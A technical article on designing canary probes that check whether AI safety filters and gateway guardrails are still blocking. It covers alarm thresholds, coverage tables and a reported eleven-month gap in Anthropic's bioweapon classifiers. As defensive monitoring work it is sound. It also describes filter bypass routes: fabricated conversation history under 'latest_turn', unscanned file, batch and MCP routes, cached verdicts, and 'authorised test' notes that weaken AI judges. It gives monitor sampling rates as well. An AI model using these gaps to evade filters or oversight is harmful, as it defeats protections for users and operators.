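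By default, Fiddler replaces a secret in an ordinary message with a label and forwards the rest with status 200, so "blocked" would be the wrong expected answer for a fake key sent this way. The caller gets a normal reply whether or not Fiddler removed the key. One solution is to put the key in the arguments of a tool call, the structured text a model outputs to run a program, because Fiddler always blocks secrets there. Another is to send the message to a stand-in for the model that returns whatever text it receives, and check the reply for the label.

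The status code alone can't confirm a block. If Fiddler is unreachable and the gateway fails closed, LiteLLM returns 400, the same code as for a real block. LiteLLM versions before 1.88.0 returned 500 for real blocks. If Fiddler's detector times out and the operator has left the failure setting on its default, Fiddler reports the action "NONE", which is also its result for harmless text. The canary probe has to read the reason in the error message to tell a real block from an outage.

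Refusals can also come from somewhere other than the filter. MuleSoft's gateway returns 403 for harmful content, but services commonly return 403 for callers without permission too, so an expired login for the canary probe could look like a successful block. The model itself may also decline the known-bad request. If it does so when the filter has failed, a canary probe that checks only for harmful answers will report success. The current version of Anthropic's page distinguishes classifier refusals from 400 errors for invalid input and from ordinary text in which the model declines. Classifier refusals arrive with status 200, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a policy category such as "cyber", which a canary probe can compare with the category it was meant to trigger.

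A full specification for a fake key might look like this:

```
known-bad request    "My API key is <fake key>"
    verdict          block
    rule             secrets / api-key
    policy version   the latest release

benign control       "My API key is in the safe"
    verdict          allow
    policy version   the latest release
```

If the expected answer names the rule that should block the request, a block by an unrelated rule, such as a length limit, doesn't count as success. If it also requires the latest policy version, the probe can catch a filter that is still using its old rules after a new release. The operator has to allow time for a release to reach every replica before treating an old version as a failure. If the filter doesn't report its version, a marker that changes daily can serve the same purpose.

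### When there is no verdict

Many canary probes would start with a line such as `if verdict == "allow": alarm()`. A filter that never responds would pass every test, because a request that times out returns no verdict, so the condition is false and no alarm sounds.

Jeon found this mistake in a release gate, a set of automatic checks that new software had to pass before release. One of the databases the checks needed hadn't been set up, so the checks that read it raised errors and the gate recorded them as unavailable. Neither of the two checks in one group ran, and only six of the eight in another did. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and reported a pass. A second rule tested whether the combined result was "false", so it didn't catch a missing result. The gate finished in 48 seconds, partly because so much of its work never ran, and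 kept reporting a pass for about two weeks.

To fix this, Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which counts as a failure. The gate now also compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and the second rule tested for "not true" instead of "false". The next build failed with the same six-out-of-eight result that had previously passed. It passed again only after the missing checks could run.

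A canary probe can follow the same principle by reporting "pass" only after it has confirmed every part of the expected answer:

```
result(bad, control):
    if bad.verdict == "allow" or control.verdict == "block":
        return "fail"
    if bad.verdict is missing or control.verdict is missing:
        return "unable to determine"
    if bad.rule != expected_rule:
        return "fail"
    if bad.version != latest or control.version != latest:
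        return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Keeping "unable to determine" separate from "fail" helps whoever responds distinguish a timeout, which may come from the network, from a harmful request that the filter let through. The operator may want to retry after one timeout, but repeated timeouts need an alarm, because nobody knows during that time whether the filter is blocking.

A canary probe's time limit should be longer than the filter's, with time added for the model's reply. Fiddler's check times out after 12 seconds by default, and the request then goes through unscanned if the guardrail fails open. A probe that times out after five seconds would report "unable to determine" when a user who waited would have got a harmful request past the filter.

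Jeon also recommends testing any such gate with an input for which every check fails to run, since a successful run can never expose this mistake. For a canary probe, the operator can write small stand-in programs that return fixed responses and confirm that the code reports the right result in each state:

| State of the filter | Known-bad request | Benign control | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
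| Working | blocked by the intended rule | allowed | pass |
| Allowing all | allowed | allowed | fail |
| Blocking all | blocked | blocked | fail |
| Unreachable, called directly | no verdict | no verdict | unable to determine |
| Unreachable, behind a gateway that fails closed | blocked | blocked | fail |
| Unreachable, behind a gateway that fails open | allowed | allowed | fail |

An unreachable filter has three rows because the gateway can turn the missing verdict into a block or a pass. Both count as failures, since a block stops real users from using the service and a pass leaves them unprotected.

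### Covering each rule family and rotating requests

One known-bad request tests one family of rules, such as those for weapons or for leaked secrets. In Fiddler, for example, if an operator lists settings for only one of its two checks, secrets or personal data, the other stops running. Someone who adjusts the secrets check could disable the personal data check this way, and a canary probe with a fake key would still pass. A second request with a made-up phone number would reveal the fault.

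A filter with ten families therefore needs at least ten known-bad requests. They can share one benign control if all ten families examine the same text, because any family that blocks everything will block the control. That makes eleven results per round, and a round with nine is incomplete even if all nine are correct. Jeon's gate derives the expected number from the list of checks, so the number rises when someone adds a check. A canary probe can do the same with its list of families.

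Rotating the requests tests more of the rules in each family. If the operator of the example filter writes one request for each of the 140 rules and sends a different one every five minutes, the canary probe covers the whole list in 11 hours and 40 minutes. It would detect a single missing rule within that time, whereas a fixed request might never detect it.

Rotation also helps if the gateway caches verdicts, because a repeated request may return yesterday's block. aphyr had a similar problem when testing Anthropic's string on web pages. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it, and the solution was to use addresses it hadn't seen before. An operator can add a new number to each request, after confirming that the number doesn't affect the score.

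Every request in the rotation has to go through the same selection process, or the false alarms caused by random choice will return. Each also needs an identifier in the results so that the operator can see whether misses are limited to one request or affect them all. If the filter stops blocking a request, adding a rule for its exact wording would turn it into a reserved string that no longer tests the rule that stopped catching it.

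### Keeping dangerous content out of requests and logs

A known-bad request can ask for something dangerous without containing any dangerous information. "Tell me how to build a bomb," for example, is blatant enough for most filters to block. The risk is that if the filter has failed, the model may give a dangerous answer, which may end up in a log. The operator can limit the reply to a few words or send the request to a stand-in for the model. Where the category allows it, the operator can avoid this risk by using fake secrets or invented personal details. A filter that inspects answers must be tested with a harmful answer, and a crude threat against an invented person is safer to store than working instructions.

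Ray's results suggest that writing "authorised test" in the request, to reassure colleagues who might be alarmed by it in the logs, could spoil the test. Adding a short note that an administrator had approved the action made 8 of 11 AI judges miss significantly more violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. One judge's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%.

Excluding canary probes from alerts by matching their text is also dangerous. AMTSO describes a worm, Bat/Bwg.a@MM, that began with the EICAR string. Many antivirus products identified it as the harmless test file when it first appeared, and EICAR and the antivirus industry tightened the definition of the test file in 2003. An attacker who learned the text of a canary probe could similarly avoid alerts by including it in a harmful request. Identifying probes by a dedicated account is safer, provided the filter treats that account like any other.

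The canary probe's log needs only the request's identifier, the verdict, the score, the rule and the policy version. The request's full text belongs in restricted storage, not in the source code. Jeon learned this while preparing *Silent Success*, after committing a list of identifying words to a repository so that an automatic check could keep them out of the published text. The next commit removed the list, but the earlier commit still contained it and was already on the remote server. Jeon had to delete the remote repository and create it again.

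## Sending the probe along every route that real traffic takes

A canary probe tests only the software that its request passes through. In a typical chatbot, a user's message goes from the browser to the application and then to a gateway, which sends it to the filter and forwards it to the model if the filter returns "allow". An operator can send the known-bad request directly to the filter, send it through the gateway as the application does, or log in and type it as a user would.

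| Fault | Straight to the filter | Through the gateway | From outside, as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule cache is empty | caught | caught | caught |
| The gateway no longer calls the filter | missed | caught | caught |
| The gateway logs the verdict but doesn't enforce it | missed | caught | caught |
| The application puts the user's text in a field the filter ignores | missed | missed | caught |
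| The application calls the model directly, without the gateway | missed | missed | caught |
| A setting exempts one group of customers | missed | caught only with that group's settings | caught only with that group's account |

A probe sent straight to the filter can address each replica by name, which helps to find a single broken one, and can read the rule, score and policy version from the filter's response. But it can still succeed when the gateway is sending no traffic to the filter.

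An outside probe catches the most faults but is harder to interpret. Many applications turn every refusal into the same apology, which doesn't show which rule or filter version blocked the request, and a redesigned login page can break the probe. An operator who runs the outside, gateway and direct probes can compare their results to locate the fault. When the outside probe reports a miss and the gateway probe doesn't, the application is the likely cause. When the gateway probe also reports a miss but the filter blocks the direct request, the fault is in how the gateway calls the filter or enforces its decision.

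Probing the full route need not use much of the model's time. *Guardrail Behavior*, API7's documentation for its AISIX gateway, says that AISIX never contacts the model when it blocks a request on the way in. If the filter is working, only the benign control reaches the model.

### Eleven months without blocking at Anthropic

The last row of the table describes a fault that Anthropic had for most of a year. Its classifiers against biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

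According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level attacker.

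The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so harmful requests left no record to review.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming (simulated attacks). Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

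Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its reasoning, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure that short conversations are low-risk in general, because an attacker who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it from a single exchange. The review is decent evidence that nobody misused the platforms on a large scale, but weaker evidence that nobody asked a single well-disguised question, which Sonnet 5 could have missed.

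Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its previous risk report in February 2026, but not what led to the discovery. In April, the month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key (a password for programs) and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers that block content on that route too. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web connects the tip with the discovery of the larger gap.

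The February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. thezvi agrees this is the right worry, and expects that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers have quite often gone around them rather than found wording that gets through.

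We can only infer what a canary probe would have done here. A probe on the public interface would presumably have passed throughout, because the flag affected only the feedback platforms. A probe sent from a contractor's account on the platform, with the flag that real contractor requests carried, could have failed on the first day. But somebody would have had to think of sending one there, and the February report suggests that nobody was thinking about the platforms.

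Simple counting might also have exposed the gap. The 1,197 flagged transcripts average between three and four a day over eleven months. Red-teaming comes in bursts and the live classifiers may have flagged fewer, but a month with no flags would have looked odd on a chart for that platform. If the classifiers normally recorded every verdict, including "allow", the gap would have been even clearer, because the chart would have shown about 400,000 exchanges a day and no verdicts. yage.ai's commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends comparing what enters a system with what leaves it in this way, keeping logging independent of any switch that disables blocking, and regularly sending requests that the filter is known to forbid.

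### A coverage table

An operator can list routes from real traffic instead of relying on anyone's memory of the architecture. The best place to collect this traffic is at the model, since every request that matters ends there. Grouping a week of requests by entry point, customer type and flags shows which routes are in use, and any group without a canary probe is a gap in coverage. A feedback platform with 400,000 exchanges a day would be hard to overlook on such a list.

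Customer type needs its own column because filters often treat customers differently on purpose. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to its safety policy includes an October 2024 plan to adjust safeguards for vetted partners, for instance for safety testing. An exemption like that needs two known-bad requests, one that it covers and one that it doesn't. The second shows whether the exemption has become wider than intended.

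Suppose a company offers an assistant through AISIX. It has attached its only guardrail, which blocks harmful text in requests and answers, to the model name `assistant`. API customers can also ask for `auto`, a group that routes each request to a suitable model, often `assistant`. The company's own code handles exemptions and an internal-use flag.

| Entry point | Customer type | Flag | Where the known-bad text is | Streamed | Result |
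|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | consumer | none | input: message | yes | blocked |
| Web chat | consumer | none | output: model's answer | yes | blocked |
| Web chat | consumer | none | input: uploaded file | no | **allowed** |
| API, `assistant` | business | none | input: message | no | blocked |
| API, `auto` | business | none | input: message | no | **allowed** |
| API, `assistant` | security researcher | hacking exemption | input: message about hacking | no | allowed, as intended |
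| API, `assistant` | security researcher | hacking exemption | input: message about weapons | no | blocked |
| Rating platform | contractor | internal use | input: message | no | depends on what the flag does |
| Coding agent | employee | internal use | input: arguments of a tool call | no | **allowed** |

The three results in bold follow from AISIX's documented behaviour. AISIX checks a request to a group using only the guardrails attached to that group, so a request to `auto` goes unchecked even when AISIX passes it to `assistant`. The coding agent calls its tools over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). Those calls don't include a model name, so a guardrail attached to a model never inspects them. The company can close both gaps by attaching the guardrail to the whole environment instead.

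That doesn't help with the uploaded file. AISIX runs no guardrail on its Files routes, even if the operator has attached one that fails closed. The telemetry doesn't show this, because a file's usage record has empty guardrail fields and no marker for the missing check. API7 advises operators to screen files before they reach the gateway. The canary probe for uploaded files then has to start outside the gateway, so that it passes through the company's own screening.

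Batch jobs may have a less obvious version of the same gap. AISIX scans the body of a batch request, but in OpenAI's batch interface that body only names a file the customer uploaded earlier, which contains the prompts. If a company uses AISIX with such batches, the guardrail would check the request but not the prompts. Submitting a one-line batch file with a known-bad prompt would show whether this happens.

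Coverage can also shrink when nobody has touched the guardrail. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to `openai/*` covers every model name that this pattern serves. If someone later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that name go to the new entry, which has only the guardrails attached to it directly. Deleting a model, key or team also deletes any attachment that names it. A guardrail that loses its last attachment stays in the configuration but checks nothing. AISIX treats this as a valid state, and the only signs are a "Not attached" label in the dashboard and a single warning in the gateway's log. Operators can guard against these changes by generating the table's rows from the configuration, so that each new model name adds a row.

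The worked table covers five entry points, five customer types, three flags, four places for the text and two streaming settings. These could combine in 600 ways, but most of the combinations can't occur, since contractors don't use the public API and consumers have no exemptions. The table's nine rows include every value at least once, which is enough to catch a fault that depends on one value alone, as Anthropic's fault depended on a flag. They would miss a fault that affects only streamed answers to API customers, so the operator should add rows for the combinations that carry the most real traffic.

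Some monitors read only a sample of requests after the fact, and the share they read also varies by route. ai.rud.is lists the rates for Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic. One monitor reads all output from common agent programs that includes the model's extended reasoning, while another reads 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools and 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. An operator who sends a probe every five minutes would wait almost two days on average (500 probes) for the monitor to read one at that rate, and more than seventeen days (5,000 probes) at 0.02%. A missing alert is therefore weak evidence that a sampled monitor has failed until the operator has sent several times that many probes.

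### Planting an answer for the output filter

A canary probe for an output filter needs a harmful answer, but asking the model for one rarely works. The input filter should block the request, and if it doesn't, the model will usually decline. The operator has to plant the answer instead.

One way is to connect the gateway to a stand-in for the model, a small program that always returns the same harmful text. This tests the real detector and enforcement. In AISIX, though, the stand-in has its own model name and needs its own guardrail attachment, so the probe would keep passing after someone removed the guardrail from `assistant`.

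A probe can test for that fault through the real model by having it assemble a marker. Suppose the output rule blocks the string "QZRVKMTW". The probe asks `assistant` to write "QZRV" and "KMTW" as one word. The request doesn't contain the full string, so the input filter has nothing to match. A working output filter blocks the reply, while a broken one lets the marker through. If the reply arrives without the marker, perhaps because the model added a space, the result is "unable to determine". The marker tests only its own rule, so the operator still needs the stand-in to test the detector.

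Audio transcription offers a third method because the caller controls what the model returns. AISIX checks the transcribed text, so the operator can upload a recording of someone reading a known-bad sentence. AISIX has no output check for generated images, video or speech. Those belong in the coverage table as gaps, since a planted answer would only confirm the documented limitation.

The probe's harmful text has to be in the visible answer, because AISIX doesn't scan the reasoning that a model generates before answering. Earlier versions did scan that reasoning incidentally on three kinds of route. On those routes, a probe with harmful text only in the reasoning would have passed before the change and failed after it, though neither version was faulty.

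A block looks different when the answer is streamed to the user piece by piece. AISIX holds the pieces back until the guardrail has checked them, but the response has often begun by then, normally with status 200. The block arrives as an error message at the end of the stream, in a format that depends on the route. Chat completions use the code `content_filter`, while the route that follows Anthropic's format sends an error with no code. The probe has to read the whole stream and compare it with an expected answer written for that route.

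The probe also has to check the reason for a block. If AISIX receives an answer that it can't parse, it refuses the response with the label `unscannable_body` and records it as blocked by a guardrail, even though the guardrail never received any text. If the stand-in sends badly formatted pieces, the probe could record these refusals as successful blocks for months.

A stand-in also lets the operator test awkward cases on purpose:

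- The harmful phrase can start in one piece of the stream and finish in the next, which a filter that checks each piece separately would miss.
- The answer can exceed the amount of text that the gateway holds back, by default 262,144 bytes in AISIX, with the harmful part at the end. AISIX then blocks the answer for its size, unless the operator has chosen `fail_open`, in which case it releases text that no guardrail has fully checked.
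- The harmful part can come in the middle, followed by a recognisable last line. Anthropic's 2024 plan was for classifiers that update their score as the model writes, and a filter of that kind may stop an answer after the user has read some of it. The probe can record how much arrived.

### Cached verdicts and old messages

A gateway may store verdicts to avoid checking the same text twice. Suppose it keeps them for 24 hours, and the filter loses its rules at 14:05. If the gateway last stored a "block" for the probe's text at 14:00, it will return that verdict until 14:00 the next day, so the probe will keep reporting success. New attacks have no stored verdict, so they go to the empty filter and get through.

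Adding a new number to each request gets past a cache that matches identical text, but perhaps not one that matches similar meaning. It is more reliable to check for evidence that the filter ran, such as a new entry in its log with the time and the request's ID. If the gateway reports a block and the filter's log has no matching entry, the verdict came from somewhere else.

A chat program usually resends the whole conversation with every message, and AISIX checks all of it by default. Operators can choose `latest_turn` instead, so that one old message doesn't block the rest of a session. AISIX then checks only what came after the model's last reply, but it still forwards the earlier messages to the model.

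The `latest_turn` setting seems to let callers bypass the filter on API routes, where they supply the conversation history. A caller could put a harmful request first, add an invented reply from the model and finish with "please continue". AISIX would check only the last message. It would still block a canary probe with known-bad text in the latest message, so an operator who uses `latest_turn` needs another probe with the text in an earlier message.

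### Marking probes without changing their treatment

Nine known-bad requests every five minutes add up to 2,592 a day. A small filter might receive one real harmful request every few days, so the probes would far outnumber real cases in its statistics. They would also run up bills, and any system that bans abusive accounts would soon ban the probes' accounts. The operator therefore needs a way to tell probes from real traffic.

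Marking each probe request with a header such as `canary: true` carries the same danger as Anthropic's internal-use flag, because any component on the route can read the header and treat the request differently. A developer might use it to skip a compute-heavy detector or to send probes to a replica with little traffic, and the probes would then test a route that no user takes.

A safer design keeps the mark out of the request:

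1. The probe gives each request a random ID in the same format as any other, and writes the ID to a private list before sending the request.
2. It sends the request from an ordinary account of the right customer type, with only the flags that such customers really have.
3. The gateway and the filter process and log the request as usual.
4. The programs that calculate statistics, invoices and bans look up the ID after the filter has given its verdict, and leave out any request on the list.

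For an outside probe, the application may assign the ID itself. The probe can then read the ID from the response, or the operator can match the request by account and time.

The ban system should check each request against a list of probe requests instead of exempting the probe's whole account. If the whole account were exempt, anyone who stole its password could attack the model without being banned. A thief's messages wouldn't be on the list, so they would count as real abuse.

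Some filters become stricter with accounts that have a history of violations. A probe's account collects more violations than almost any real user's, so the filter might block a borderline request from the probe but allow the same request from a new customer. The benign control may not reveal this, because the filter may still allow harmless text. To check, the operator can occasionally send the same known-bad request from a new account and compare the scores. As in Ray's matched pairs, the two requests then differ in only one respect, the account.

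Probes should stay in the filter's log even when they are left out of the statistics. A few minutes after each block, the probe can search the log for its ID and raise an alarm if the entry is missing. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, this search would have found no entries from the start.

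## How often to probe and when to raise the alarm

For each canary probe, an operator has to choose the interval between probes, T, and the number of misses in a row, k, that sets off the alarm. A shorter T and a lower k reduce the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a failure to the alarm. A higher k reduces false alarms, because a working filter may occasionally miss a probe.

### Detection delay

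Suppose a filter stops blocking at a random moment between two probes. The next probe, which is the first miss, comes T/2 later on average and at most T later. The alarm needs k − 1 further misses, each a full interval apart:

```
average delay = T/2 + (k − 1)T
longest delay = kT
```

With one probe a minute and an alarm after three misses, the alarm goes off an average of 150 seconds after the filter stops blocking, and at most 180 seconds after. If the filter receives 200 requests a second and 0.5% of them are harmful, one harmful request arrives every second, so about 150 get through before the alarm.

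The formula leaves out how long the last probe takes and how long the alarm takes to reach someone. A filter that wrongly answers "allow" does so quickly, but if nothing answers, the probe waits until its time limit. With a limit of 20 seconds and a monitoring system that takes another 30 seconds to send its message, the average in this example rises to 200 seconds.

Quick retries shorten the delay before an alarm and add few requests. After a miss, the probe can repeat the request every five seconds instead of waiting for the next scheduled run, so the third miss comes ten seconds after the first. For a probe that runs every minute and raises the alarm after three misses in a row, this cuts the average delay from 150 seconds to 40. Even a probe that runs every five minutes would raise the alarm after 160 seconds on average, though the longest delay would be just over five minutes. However,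 a brief network fault can disrupt all three attempts.

A filter that handles few requests can use fewer probes. The filter with 20,000 requests a day, one in 50,000 of them harmful, receives a harmful request every two and a half days on average. If a probe runs every five minutes and three misses trigger the alarm, the alarm comes an average of 12.5 minutes after the filter fails, and only about one failure in 290 would let a harmful request through before then. This estimate assumes that harmful requests arrive at random, and a burst of them during a failure could let many more through.

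### False alarms from a healthy filter

Let p be the probability that a working filter misses the probe, and E(k) the average number of probes until k misses in a row. To reach k misses in a row, the filter first has to reach k − 1, which takes E(k−1) probes on average. One more probe then either completes the run, with probability p, or sends the count back to zero:

```
E(k) = E(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k)
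E(k) = (E(k−1) + 1) / p
```

With E(0) = 0, this gives an average of 1/p for one miss, 1/p + 1/p² for two, and 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ for three. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) gives an equivalent formula for the average at any k, (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p)p^k).

If a working filter misses 1% of probes, it takes 1,010,100 probes on average to get three misses in a row. At one probe a minute, that is one false alarm in about two years. If it misses 15%, as Llama-Guard-3-8B does on Ray's curated set, it takes only 347 probes on average, or about four false alarms a day.

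| Misses needed | Average delay | False alarms, p = 0.1% | False alarms, p = 1% | False alarms, p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 s | 1.4 a day | 14 a day | 216 a day |
| 2 | 90 s | one in 1.9 years | one a week | 28 a day |
| 3 | 150 s | one in 1,900 years | one in 1.9 years | 4 a day |
| 4 | 210 s | practically never | one in 190 years | one in 39 hours |

Raising k, the number of misses required before an alarm, by one adds a minute to the delay and makes false alarms rarer by a factor of about 1/p, where p is the chance that a working filter misses the known-bad request. That factor is 100 when p is 1% but only about 7 when p is 15%, so if a working filter often misses the request, the operator gains more by replacing it than by raising k.

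Probing often with a higher k also works better than probing rarely with a low one. A probe that runs every five minutes and raises the alarm on the first miss has an average delay of 150 seconds, the same as the once-a-minute probe with k = 3. But at p = 1%, the five-minute probe would cause almost three false alarms a day.

These figures are for a single probe. An operator who runs each of the nine probes in the coverage table once a minute, with a separate count for each, should expect a false alarm about every 78 days at p = 1% and k = 3.

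### Why three misses may be no better than one

The calculation assumes that probe results are independent. But a deterministic classifier gives the same text the same verdict every time, so if a healthy filter misses the known-bad request once, it will miss it on every run. This triggers a false alarm within minutes, and raising k only delays it.

Real classifiers are usually close to this extreme. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted models that judge which of two answers is better, sending each model the same 50 requests twice. Four models made the same choice both times for every request, and the fifth did so for 96% of requests. The models' probabilities shifted by 0.007 to 0.039 on average and never by more than 0.111. These models aren't safety filters, but in a filter, shifts of that size would matter only for a known-bad request that scores close to the threshold.

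A filter that uses a general language model may give more variable verdicts. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail really causes, a model produced byte-identical sets of 100 answers in repeated runs, but the language model grading them changed its verdict on 3 to 7 answers. Most of those were presumably borderline, so verdicts on blatantly harmful requests should change less often.

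Repeating a check doesn't help much when its errors come from the input. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a tool that checks the results an AI agent gets from other services and repeats any check that fails. Some of its checks are patterns learned from earlier correct results, and their false alarms tended to recur on the second try. So when a learned check fails, SilentGuard warns the agent instead of withholding the result.

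Temporary faults also break the assumption that probes fail independently. Suppose the network between the probe and a healthy filter fails for 14 minutes every night. About 1% of the day's probes fail, but they fail in a row, so the operator gets an alarm every night instead of one every two years.

### Counting partial failures and missing results

A rule that requires several misses in a row can fail to detect a fault that comes and goes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts for services that fall short of a reliability target, describes a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never fires, although the outages use up 35% of the errors the target allows in a month. Google advises against such rules because a single good reading resets the timer.

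For a canary probe, the operator can raise the alarm after, for example, three misses in the last five probes instead of three in a row. With one probe a minute, a complete failure still triggers the alarm on the third probe, after an average of 150 seconds. A fault that affects every second probe triggers it on the fifth, whereas the three-in-a-row rule would never detect it. If a working filter misses 1% of probes, the three-of-five rule causes a false alarm about every four months instead of every two years, which most teams could probably accept.

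The count also has to handle "unable to determine" results, such as timeouts. If a timeout resets the count to zero, a filter that alternates between missing the probe and timing out will never set off the alarm. A simple solution is to sound the alarm when the last confirmed pass is more than kT old. Its average delay is also T/2 + (k − 1)T, and it works whether the filter misses the probe, the request times out or the probing program has stopped. Any pass resets this rule, so it should run alongside the window rule.

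### Estimating the miss rate from clean runs

To use the false alarm formula, an operator needs a value for p, and a well-chosen request may never miss during testing. Zero misses in 20 runs doesn't mean that p is zero. The rule of succession, which dates from the eighteenth century, handles this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary miss to the record. After n clean runs and no misses, the estimate is

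```
p = 1 / (n + 2)
```

SilentGuard uses this estimate for its learned checks and will withhold a result only if the check's estimated false alarm rate is 1% or lower. That takes 98 clean examples, since 1/(98 + 2) is 1%. None of its learned checks had that many. Any cutoff below 1.85%, the estimate for 52 clean examples (1/54), would have led to the same decisions.

A canary probe that runs once a minute collects 98 clean runs in under two hours. The resulting 1% is a best guess for p, but values up to about 3% remain plausible at 95% confidence. The difference matters because the formula cubes p when k is 3. At p = 3%, false alarms would come about every 27 days.

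The rule of succession also assumes that runs are independent, and identical requests to a deterministic filter are not. The operator will get a more realistic estimate by varying the wording of the request and spreading the runs over a week that includes busy hours and at least one software release. Timeouts should count as misses in this estimate if they count towards the alarm.

### One broken replica among twenty

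Suppose the filter has 20 replicas and one has lost its rules. The gateway picks a replica at random for each request, so a probe reaches the broken one with probability 1/20. The formula for false alarms also applies, with p = 0.05. Getting three misses in a row takes 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 probes on average, or almost six days at one probe a minute.

The broken replica handles 5% of the traffic. In the example with one harmful request a second, it would let about 25,000 through in six days, while the dashboard showed the filter passing 95% of its probes.

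Changing the alarm rule helps only partly. An alarm that requires three misses among the last five probes would take about 27 hours on average to go off. An alarm on the first miss would take about 20 minutes, but at p = 1% it would also produce 14 false alarms a day. Some kinds of routing are worse than random. If a gateway with little other traffic sends requests to the replicas in strict rotation, successive probes always go to different replicas, so there are never three misses in a row. A probe that keeps its network connection open may reach only one working replica for days.

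Each replica therefore needs its own probe and its own count. If every replica gets one probe a minute, the average delay for a single broken replica is again 150 seconds, and about eight harmful requests get through. The operator then sends 20 probes a minute instead of one. At p = 1%, the operator should expect a false alarm about every 35 days. These direct probes supplement the one sent through the gateway.

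If the filter's response identifies the replica, the operator can instead leave the routing random, keep sending one probe a minute and count the results separately for each replica. Each replica then gets a probe every 20 minutes on average, so three misses take about an hour. In either design, the list of replicas should come from the platform, so that a replica added during a busy hour shows up as untested instead of being left out.

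Google describes a similar problem with combining several small services for alerting, because one service may fail completely without registering in the combined figure.

Rotating the known-bad requests causes the same problem. If the filter has lost one of its 140 rules and the probe sends a different request every five minutes, only one probe in 140 misses, so an alarm that needs three misses in a row never goes off. Counting misses separately for each request would take about 29 hours to reach three. Repeating a missed request after a few seconds cuts this to just under six hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for that request's turn.

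### Sixteen hours of failed canary runs

A sensible interval and threshold are not enough if the alarm never goes out, as an incident in April 2026 shows. Sanctum's *The Reasoner That Went Quiet* (2026) describes how the project's language model server, which was not a safety filter, stopped answering questions for about sixteen hours while its health checks succeeded.

A cleanup command on another branch of the code had deleted the server's program file, so the platform could not start a new copy. The old process had received a shutdown order and was waiting for a hung request to finish. It had already dropped the model from memory, but it still accepted connections and answered requests at only one address, which returned a fixed list of available models. The health check requested that list every 60 seconds and got status 200 within 25 milliseconds.

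Sanctum also had a canary that sent a real chat message every ten minutes. Over sixteen hours it timed out on every run, about 96 times, and logged each failure. The alarm was supposed to go off after two failures in a row, which by the formula takes 15 minutes on average and 20 at most, plus the timeout, but nobody received one. The team was about to sign off the new server as stable when a manual test the next morning got no answer.

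Sanctum attributes the missed alarm to the threshold, which was set at two failures because the canary sometimes failed harmlessly when the server's cache was cold. But 96 failures in a row exceed that threshold, so something between the log and the alarm must also have been broken. Perhaps each run started its count from zero, or nobody had connected the count to a notification. A third monitor detected the missing program file every hour but recorded it as a minor warning inside a longer log line.

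The repair took less than six minutes. Sanctum kept both existing checks, added a third that checks the program file every five minutes, and concluded that each check needs its own way to raise an alarm. The team had kept chat messages out of the 60-second check because in an earlier incident those messages had queued behind long answers and the monitor had caused an outage.

### Proof tests in industrial safety

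Engineers in the chemical and oil industries have long dealt with safety devices that can fail without anyone noticing. A storage tank, for example, may have a valve that shuts off the inflow if the level gets too high. If the valve jams open, the fault may go unnoticed until the tank overfills. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, describes the usual remedy, a periodic proof test that reveals dangerous failures the system's own diagnostics miss. The arithmetic for these tests comes from IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems.

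Let λ be the number of hidden failures per year and T the time between tests, in years. If λT is small, it is roughly the probability of a failure in one interval. A failure starts halfway through the interval on average and stays hidden for T/2. The expected unprotected time per interval is therefore λT × T/2, and dividing by T gives the share of time without protection:

```
unprotected share = λT / 2
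```

A device that fails once a year and is tested monthly gives no protection for 1 × (1/12) / 2 of the time, or about 4%, which is 15 days a year. The same would be true of a filter that fails once a year and is tested by hand every month. With one probe a minute and k = 3, that filter would give no protection for 150 seconds a year before the alarm goes off, or about 0.0005% of the time.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret the result as both the average share of time the device is down and the probability that it fails when needed. The second interpretation needs more care. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to devices that face at most one real demand a year and are tested much more often than that, so that testing will normally reveal a failure before a demand occurs.

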